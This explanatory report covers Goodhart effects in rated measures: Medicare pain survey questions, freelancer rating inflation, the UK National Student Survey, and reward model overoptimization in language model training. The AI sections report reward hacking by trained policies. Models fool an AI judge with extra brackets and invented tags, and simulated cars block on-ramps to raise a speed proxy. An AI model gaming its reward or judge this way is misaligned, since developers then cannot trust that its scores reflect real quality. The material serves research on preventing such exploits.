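CMS then tried to improve the measure. From January 2018, the survey asked how often staff talked with patients about their pain instead of how well staff controlled it. CMS (2017) renamed the set of questions "Communication About Pain". A nurse who carefully explained why a patient could not have more morphine might score badly on the old questions and well on the new ones.

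The new wording made opioids a less obvious way to get a high score, partly because it measured communication about pain instead of pain relief. A patient can have good conversations about pain and still be in severe pain all night. The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, opposed the change. Hospitals owe patients both relief and communication, and whether the new questions were better depends on which of them Medicare wanted to measure.

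CMS dropped the new questions before anyone found out how well they would work. In 2018 it decided that even these questions could press staff to prescribe more opioids, a concern it repeats in a later filing. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that CMS first planned to drop them from January 2022, out of an "abundance of caution". Congress had meanwhile passed a law on the opioid crisis, which CMS (2018) cites along with the risk of overprescribing. The final rule is in the Federal Register (2018). The survey shrank from 32 questions to 29 for patients who left hospital from October 2019, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019).

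The reworded questions had lasted 21 months. They had never counted toward payment, and CMS had not planned to publish the results until October 2020. HFMA, an association for health finance staff, reports that the law also barred Medicare from publishing those results or paying hospitals by them. So Medicare abandoned its improved measure because of pressure from payment, which it had already removed, and from publication, which had not yet begun. It could have kept the questions for confidential feedback, at least long enough to see whether hospitals with better scores prescribed more.

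Removing pain from the payment formula has lasted, but rewording the questions has not. CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists the parts of the survey that will count toward payment up to fiscal 2030, and none concerns pain. However, CMS can no longer use the national survey to tell whether hospitals are treating pain worse. Hospitals can add their own questions, but CMS does not receive the answers.

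No published study appears to have isolated the effect on opioid prescribing when Medicare stopped tying payment to the pain questions. NBER's *Hospital Payment Incentives and Opioid Prescribing* describes a project on the subject, funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, but lists no results. A before-and-after comparison would mislead because prescribing was already changing. *Changes in postoperative opioid prescribing across three diverse healthcare systems, 2010–2020* found that prescriptions after surgery fell early in the decade in the veterans' health system and soon afterwards among Medicaid patients, but rose slightly at an academic medical centre. The veterans' system had started its own opioid programme in 2013. States were also acting. CMS reports that the number of New York patients who saw several prescribers to get opioids fell by 75% within a year of a new monitoring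 rule.

A better study would compare hospitals inside the payment scheme with exempt ones, before and after fiscal 2018. Most state and national opioid policies applied to both groups, so a difference between them would more likely come from the payment change. Even then, the effect of a 0.055% incentive might be too small to detect unless the researchers knew which hospitals had been passing the pressure on to their doctors.

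### Private ratings that began to count

The labour market case avoids many of these difficulties because the platform recorded nearly everything. Employers there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and data entry, and rate them from one to five stars when a contract ends. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found in *Reputation Inflation* that the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. (They give the period as six years in one place, but elsewhere they use the same figures for the start and end of data running from 2007 to 2016.) The average rating rose from 3.74 stars to 4.85.

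To check whether ratings rose because freelancers got better, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the wording, then applied it to later reviews. The wording became more positive, but the predicted average rose only from 3.96 to 4.25 stars, while the actual average rose to 4.86. About two-thirds of the increase was therefore inflation. A simpler check also showed inflation. Employers who used exactly the same sentence gave 0.11 stars more in 2015 than in 2008, about half of the total rise between those years. Both estimates assume that words kept their meaning. If employers now write "great" about work they once called "good", inflation was even higher.

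Employers were more candid when the freelancer could not see the answer. In 2013 the platform added a confidential question about whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised to use the answers only internally. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% still gave four stars or more in public. Almost no one gave a low public rating to a freelancer they said they would hire again.

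From June 2014 employers gave the confidential rating on a scale from 0 to 10. For ten months the average drifted down, while public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly. In March 2015 the platform announced that it would combine the private ratings into a score on each freelancer's profile. It updated the score only after five new ratings had come in, so freelancers could not tell who had given which. The question and the scale stayed the same. Only the consequences changed, which increased the pressure on the rating, the opposite of the pressure remedy.

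The private ratings began to rise almost at once, although the reviews' wording did not become more positive. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, ratings jumped by 0.07 points relative to the level predicted from the reviews and then gained another 0.011 points a month, for a total of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale after a year. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years.

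The seven-year figure is a straight-line projection, and Filippas and colleagues expect ratings to rise more slowly as they near the top of the scale. There was no group of employers whose ratings stayed private, so the study had to use the reviews as the comparison. Still, the timing is hard to explain any other way. The result is closer to the research on managers, who also rate people they deal with personally, than to the research on students, whose ratings hardly respond to stakes.

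It also gives a rough idea of how quickly candour is lost. An organisation that collects honest ratings in confidence and then starts using them doesn't lose all the honesty at once. It may get useful information for a few years, though the average in this case was already about 9.1 out of 10 and had little room to rise.

### Why employers inflate, and two ways to stop them

Filippas and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a single choice. An employer has had a bad experience and must decide whether to admit it. Honesty is worth some amount b to the employer. A bad rating costs the freelancer an amount Δw in future earnings, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, through guilt, fear of complaints or worry about a reputation for harshness. The employer gives a good rating anyway if

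c × Δw ≥ b.

Suppose a bad rating costs the freelancer $100, the employer cares a tenth as much about that loss as about their own, and honesty is worth $6 to the employer. The employer inflates the rating because avoiding the freelancer's loss is worth $10 to them, which is more than $6. The platform could lower the pressure by making a bad rating cost the freelancer less than $60. Or it could change the rating scale so that a false answer feels more dishonest and honesty becomes worth more than $10 to the employer.

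Lowering Δw works, but it defeats the purpose if employers need the ratings to choose between freelancers. If a bad rating doesn't hurt a freelancer, the next employer either learns nothing from it or doesn't act on it. Anonymity targets c instead. The platform tried it with its batches of five, but ratings still rose, so Filippas and colleagues suspect that guilt matters more than fear of retaliation. They cite an Airbnb experiment in which hiding each side's review until both had written one reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points.

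The model allows only good and bad ratings, and this simplification affects how inflation develops. As more employers lie, a good rating becomes less informative and the penalty for a bad one shrinks, which slows inflation. On a real five-star scale, a four-star rating becomes more damaging as it becomes rarer, which encourages further inflation. In the data, ratings rise fast at first and then level off, but the model alone can't explain why people came to see four stars as a bad rating.

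### Words instead of stars

A later trial on the same platform tried to make false praise harder to give. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyses this 90-day experiment, run in the summer of 2018, which added one optional question to the feedback form. The platform randomly assigned employers to different versions of the question. One asked for an overall rating from 0 to 5. Others offered six verbal answers, ranging, for example, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" or from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Each verbal scale had three positive answers, one neutral and two negative, so that an employer could be kind without choosing the top one.

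On the numerical version, 80.6% of answers were the maximum, compared with no more than 35.8% on any verbal version. The numerical version and one of the verbal ones used the same question, "How would you rate this freelancer overall?", so the difference between those two came from the answer choices alone. Garg and Johari argue that employers don't feel dishonest when they give five stars for mediocre work, because that is what five stars has come to mean. But calling someone the best freelancer they have ever hired is a plain lie if it isn't true, so in the model's terms the verbal choices raise b.

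To test lower stakes directly, another version asked employers to compare the freelancer with others they had hired and told them that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score. The average was 3.78 with this note and 3.76 without it, on about 27,000 jobs each. The two distributions did not differ significantly (p > 0.1), whereas those of every other pair of versions clearly did.

How much this trial shows depends on what employers thought the question was for. At face value, it is the most direct comparison of the two remedies in the three cases, and the better measure comes out well ahead. But the question was optional and appeared beside private ratings that did feed into a freelancer's public score, and the version without the note did not state its consequences. Employers who assumed that an extra survey question would not count already had nothing at stake, so the note changed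 nothing for them. The trial therefore tested the effect of reassuring employers about stakes rather than removing stakes they knew about. The rise in private ratings after March 2015 is better evidence about the effect of known stakes.

Employers gave top marks on the numerical version from the start, even though its stakes were as unclear as those of the other versions. They seem to have picked up the habit from years of inflated star ratings. If so, an institution that lowers the stakes on an inflated score may not get candid answers again until it also changes the scale.

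Ratings on the verbal scales did not visibly inflate during the trial. Garg and Johari contrast this with the platform's early days in 2007, when the average star rating rose by about 0.3 points in three months. But the private ratings, a more recent comparison, rose by only 0.011 points a month after their initial jump. That is about 0.03 points over 90 days on a ten-point scale, which would be nearly invisible on a chart. Garg and Johari did find signs of slow inflation among employers who gave many ratings, perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. A software fault had also led them to exclude some of the busiest employers. They acknowledge that norms might shift again over a longer period.

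A wider spread also doesn't prove that the ratings were more accurate. The trial did not test whether freelancers with better verbal ratings did better work on their next job. In one version the platform shuffled the answers, and employers picked whichever came first 25.2% of the time instead of the expected 16.7%, so some of them were barely reading. Careless answers also spread ratings out, so some of the spread was noise, though this can't account for most of the gap between 80.6% and 35.8%.

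The sensible next step would have been to show the verbal ratings on freelancers' profiles and track them for a few years. An employer who knew that any rating below "Best" would lose the freelancer work might become more willing to lie. Kentucky's school test also looked good at first. The working paper version of the inflation study held that rating systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The published version, *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), concludes only that ratings become less informative in the long run under typical designs, so a better design might avoid the problem.

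### The UK's National Student Survey

The National Student Survey asks final-year undergraduates across the UK about their courses. It became more important when the government used it in the Teaching Excellence Framework, which rated universities gold, silver or bronze. The first full results came out in 2017, and three of the framework's six core measures came from the survey. Critics said student satisfaction was a poor guide to teaching quality, and later that year the government halved the survey's weight.

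If the other three measures kept their weight, the survey's share fell from a half to a third, and measures such as dropout and employment rates counted for more. Universities were under as much pressure as before to win gold, but their rating depended less on student opinion. Newspapers also kept using the survey in their league tables, much as Medicare kept publishing its pain scores.

The stakes had already damaged the survey. The National Union of Students objected to government plans to link the framework to tuition fees and called on students to boycott the survey in 2017. At several universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, too few students answered for the results to be usable. In most cases of gaming, the people being rated distort the score, but here the raters withheld their answers in protest at the government's plans.

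The measure changed later. In 2020 ministers complained that the survey encouraged universities to lower their standards and inflate grades, and asked the English regulator, the Office for Students, to review it. The 2023 survey no longer asked students in England whether they were satisfied overall, though students in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still answered an overall satisfaction question. The framework had never used the overall question as a core measure, so dropping it did not reduce the framework's pressure on universities. It did remove a single number that league tables and university advertising could easily use, although anyone can still average the remaining answers.

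No study appears to have isolated the effect of either change on teaching, grading or survey answers. The 2023 survey also introduced new questions and answer choices, which broke the comparison with earlier years. Degree grades would be better evidence, since the complaint was that universities inflated them to please students. A researcher could compare grades in England with those in the rest of the UK before and after 2023, as economists once did with school league tables in Wales. The comparison would have to allow for the pandemic, when many universities marked more generously.

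## What does keeping a trained model close to its starting point achieve?

Keeping a model close to its starting point limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model, but it does not correct those errors. In OpenAI's experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point worked much like ending training early, whereas a bigger reward model or more data raised the best achievable result. Newer ways of limiting drift have outperformed this penalty, though mostly in tests on small models.

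### The penalty and a one-in-a-million exploit

Developers who use the penalty train the policy to maximize

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

where the reward is the reward model's score. To find the KL divergence, take each response that the trained policy gives, work out how many times likelier it has become than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always gave one response, which the reference policy gave once in a million times, would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The number λ (lambda) is the price of a nat in points of reward.

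This problem has an exact solution, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / λ)

with all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy produces one worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 20, while every other response scores 0. At λ = 2, the formula multiplies the weight of this exploit by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the trained policy produces it about 2% of the time. At λ = 1, the multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the policy produces the exploit about 99.8% of the time. The change is abrupt because halving λ squares the multiplier. The exploit reaches 50% at a λ of about 1.45, and a developer who did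 not know about the exploit would have no reason to keep λ above that value.

Capping the reward changes the measure, unlike raising λ, and a cap of 5 would keep the exploit to about 0.015% even at λ = 1.

The penalty also holds back good responses that the starting model rarely gives. If the one-in-a-million response were a brilliant proof that deserved its 20 points, λ = 2 would also limit its probability to 2%.

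### Choosing the best of n

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-n selection, the reference policy writes n responses to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As long as no two responses tie, the divergence from the reference policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. Pressure therefore grows very slowly with n, and OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. Small amounts can be enough, though. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites.

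Unlike the penalty, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can make a response at most n times more common, however high its score. With n = 64, the one-in-a-million exploit would appear at most 0.0064% of the time, whether it scored 20 or 20 million. With n = 60,000, this limit rises to about 6%.

### OpenAI's test with a stand-in for human judges

To see when more optimization starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and asking people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against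 the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is overoptimization, meaning optimization past the point where the true goal stops improving and begins to get worse. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

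reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α (alpha) sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β (beta) sets how soon the reward model's errors take over. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after looking at n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2 (values invented for illustration). The gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats. A developer who goes on to 10 nats gets 1.16. Staying closer to the starting model could recover the difference, but it can't raise the score above 1.25. If a better reward model halves β, the score at 6.25 nats rises to 1.88 and the peak rises to 2.5 at 25 nats, so the developer can also safely optimize harder.

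In the experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all of the benefit of a larger reward model came from errors taking over later. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

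Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of various sizes, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, but stopping a run without a penalty at that distance would have given the same gold score. At any given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

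This experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two remedies in AI training, and improving the measure clearly worked better. Stopping early still helps, since a run that stops near the peak avoids the decline that follows. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The gold model is also a reward model, built much like the ones it was used to judge, so it may share blind spots with them that people do not have. The experiment also does not cover errors in human judgment, which would affect the gold standard itself.

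Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect to explain the shape of the curves. Random noise alone would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it, as in the example of hiring the best-rated of 100 lecturers. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For instance, longer answers may be better among the responses that the reward model learned from, and training then pushes the policy to write answers far longer than any of those. Keeping the policy close to its starting point counters such effects by limiting how far its answers move from those responses. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial effects, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

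A divergence limit in nats does not transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and could also diverge further before it did harm. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically go to about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That figure is years old and comes from particular reward models, so it is not a general safety limit.

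The larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also used their curve to estimate how much it helps to pause training several times and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons. The predicted gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen.

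### How much movement can the data support?

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

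Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the safe distance grows with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

where σ (sigma) is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

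The formula contains two limits, and the smaller one caps the policy's gain. The first is how much a policy can gain by moving K nats from its starting point, even with a perfect reward. The second arises because the comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, so the policy can't expect to do better than the best relevant response among those. The logarithm appears because the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 × log m) standard deviations above the average. This grows slowly with m, which is why the best of 100 applicants is only modestly better than the best of 10.

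Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. The data can then support a divergence of about 6.9 nats. With a million comparisons, it can support 9.2 nats, and the largest possible gain rises by about 15%. According to the formula, the extra data would bring no gain if the developer kept the limit at 6.9 nats. Loosening the limit without adding data would also bring no gain, and the policy might start to exploit the reward model's errors. This matches the earlier model of gamed ratings, in which a score should get more weight if it is harder to manipulate.

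Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when they randomly flipped about a third of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. The evidence for the square root specifically is weaker, because log M alone explained almost as much of the variation for the smallest model (99.0%).

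The best gold scores in this test came from using the gold model to choose n, which a developer could not do. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already generated, rather than training policies by reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that a developer who collects much more data should loosen the penalty, but only slightly.

### When a small divergence hides a huge reward

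The exploit in the example above scored 20, but the penalty can fail completely if some errors are vastly larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Another policy behaves the same way, except that once in every 100,000 responses it gives one scoring over a million. Its average reward is at least 10 points higher, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats. Even rarer and more extreme exploits could achieve the same gain with less divergence, so no value of λ is high enough for the penalty to always outweigh the gain. The other 99,999 responses are no better or worse than before, so the true quality has barely changed. If the chance of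 a reward above t were exp(−t) instead, the tail would not be heavy. Gaining the same 10 points would then require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, and the penalty could work.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they do not prove that training will find them. They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

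The second condition matters as much as the first, because optimization can fail even when the tails are light and there is no systematic bias. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large, unbiased errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses that the model happened to overrate, and selecting harder brings the average quality back to where it started.

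One study tested whether light or heavy tails occur in practice by examining two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The study also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best text found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while diverging from its starting point by about 13 nats, so the text was not a useful exploit. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a stronger search might find a more damaging one.

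If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

Limiting the reward would rule out the disaster that heavy tails can cause, but it can do harm when the true stakes are unlimited. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. If its reward is capped, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

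### Knowing when to stop

If the penalty works like stopping early, a developer might stop early instead, but the true reward is hidden, so its peak is hard to spot. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop that doesn't require observing the true reward. They worked with small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross without falling off a cliff, and paired each true reward with proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the program optimized the proxy harder.

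The explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible points form a region with flat sides. Optimization first moves the point straight in the direction that raises the proxy, and if the proxy is at all reasonable, this raises the true reward too. When the point reaches a side, it has to move along that side instead. This still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each later change of direction carries the same risk, and the proxy rises less per step.

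The rule uses that slowdown to decide when training should stop. The developer needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is 0° when the two rank all policies identically and 90° when they are unrelated. Training should stop once the rate of proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate, falls below the sine of the bound. With a bound of 30°, training stops when the rate falls to half the fastest possible. A more accurate proxy, with a bound of 10°, allows training to continue until the rate falls to 17%.

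The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost this much because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the bound might fall, and the actual true reward would usually have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding the fall is essential. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

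### Penalties that are harder on rare behaviour

A KL penalty is relatively small even when a very rare response becomes common. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing it with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. With λ = 1, the one-in-a-million exploit becomes common under the KL penalty once its reward exceeds about 14. Under their penalty, which uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the reward would have to exceed about 1,000. The two penalties are in different units, so it is more informative to compare how the thresholds grow as exploits become rarer. For an exploit 100 times rarer, they are about 18 and 10,000. Their penalty also raises the threshold for rare but excellent responses.

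Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to penalize differences in how often the policy reaches each situation, as well as differences in the actions it chooses there. A standard penalty compares only the actions, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was close to the reference policy by the standard measure, yet the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can differ for agents that act over many steps.

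They also prove that a proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. In their formula, the required strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation under the reference policy. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the required strength by a quarter.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
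|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The figures, from Laidlaw and colleagues, are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better. Without a penalty, the trained policy always scored well below the reference policy. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely.

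Most of the benefit came from having some penalty at all. The ordinary KL penalty prevented a disaster in all five tasks, but it also prevented any real improvement in diabetes care and the pandemic task. The chi-squared penalty did much better in diabetes care. For the language model, its advantage was only 0.13 points, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, which is weak evidence for switching. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not normally do. The chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who had to guess.

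### Moving the starting point, or avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the makers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty, which penalizes distance from the starting model, for tasks with automatically checked answers. The makers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. Ackermann and colleagues tested two alternatives.

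A developer can reset the reference policy by periodically replacing it with the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. On a summarization task judged by a gold model, this raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters. It also helped two other models but made no real difference to a fourth (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). In theory, several resets allow the same final policy as one weaker penalty. But when Ackermann and colleagues weakened the penalty instead, no setting matched the resets, so the path training takes matters as well as how far the model moves from its starting point.

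Their explanation is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a tiny change to the model would lose most of the reward. An AI judge might give top marks to a wrong answer only because of odd formatting. A good answer should still score well after a small change. The other alternative, gradient regularization, therefore penalizes steepness directly. It steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, without limiting how far the policy moves. The extra calculation slowed each model update, but writing the responses took far longer than updating, with or without it.

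| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
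| Mathematics with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with an automatic check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with an automatic check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The figures, from Ackermann and colleagues, are win rates against a reference response for general instructions and the share of correct answers for mathematics. Gradient regularization scored highest in every row. The worst failure was the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an AI judge and no restraint, whose accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the AI-judge experiments, unrestrained models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

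The mathematics rows also allow a rough comparison of the two remedies. When the smaller model was trained without restraint, replacing the AI judge with an automatic check raised accuracy from 20.7% to 52.1%, while the best restraint raised it only to 41.0%. With the automatic check, adding the KL penalty made the smaller model worse, because the penalty held back useful learning and there were few errors for it to prevent.

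Gradient regularization is hard to classify as simply optimizing less. It does not change the measure, since every response keeps the same score, but it also does not limit how far training may go. It mainly changes which high-scoring policies training is likely to reach. If a reward model is wrong across a broad region, the method could steer training toward that region. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but the largest model they trained had 3 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

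### Restraint when the model is in use

A developer who uses best-of-n can weaken the selection without retraining the model. Soft best-of-n picks among the n candidates at random, favoring higher scores. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, a typical setting would pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study soft best-of-n and a second method, in which n varies at random from prompt to prompt. Under their assumptions, the second method comes within 0.007 nats of the exact solution to the penalized objective, so a developer can get nearly the same effect as the penalty without training a new model for every λ.

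Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a wide class of such methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their procedure, HedgeTune, looks for that point. In a test where they reversed the reward model's ranking for the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With reward models trained on noisy comparisons, tuning reached the peak of the true reward and avoided its decline. When the reward model was wrong throughout, the best choice was to ignore it and use the reference policy.

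HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with true scores, perhaps from careful judges or from a better reward model that is too expensive to use every time. Similarly, Karwowski and colleagues' method needs a bound on the proxy's error, and Laidlaw and colleagues' method needs the proxy's correlation with the true reward. To limit optimization by the right amount, a developer has to know how wrong the proxy is, which requires a better measurement on at least a small sample.

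Wang and colleagues use such a sample to adjust the weight on the reference policy as well as on the reward. Their method can sharpen the reference policy, for example by raising the probability of an answer from 80% to 94% when the only alternative has 20%. On multiple-choice science questions, they paired a model that was right 63.4% of the time with artificial reward models of varying accuracy and set the weights using 200 questions. The combination generally did better than either part alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, the best weight on it was negative, because the answer it scored highest was a useful sign of which answer to avoid. A distance penalty cannot make the weight negative, because it can at most reduce the influence of a bad reward to zero.

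The newest test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), examines models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, with a second model scoring each candidate movement for safety and task progress. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured movements that the second model had scored too highly. Soft selection among 75 candidates gave only "a modest mitigation", because no single setting was best for both safety and progress under every type of scoring error.

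## What does a better reward signal achieve?

A better reward signal lets a developer optimize harder before the results get worse, but each way of improving it removes only some kinds of error. Combining several reward models cancels the mistakes that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. Automatic answer checks remove most errors of judgment, and in 2025 several developers who used them dropped the KL penalty. But a policy can still exploit faults in the checks or neglect whatever they don't cover.

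| Improvement | Error it mainly removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More comparisons of the same kind | Random error on familiar responses | Errors on responses unlike those in the data |
| Fresh comparisons of current responses | Errors on responses the policy has begun to give | Mistakes that human judges make, and exploits the policy has yet to find |
| Several reward models combined | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models share |
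| Correction of a known bias | That bias | Biases nobody has noticed |
| Written grading criteria | Vagueness about what to reward | Mistakes in applying the criteria |
| Automatic checks | Most errors in judging a final answer | Faults in the check, and everything outside it |

### New judgments on new responses

The most obvious way to improve a reward model is to train it on more human comparisons. Comparisons of the same kind as the old ones make the model more accurate on responses like those it has already seen. But reward training changes what the policy writes, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike any in its data. Comparisons of the policy's current responses address this directly.

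In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model badly overrates it. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses and has only an 18% chance of including this exploit. Doubling the dataset raises the chance to 33%. But once training has raised the exploit's frequency to 2%, 1,000 new comparisons of the policy's responses would include it about 40 times, and the human judges would mark it down.

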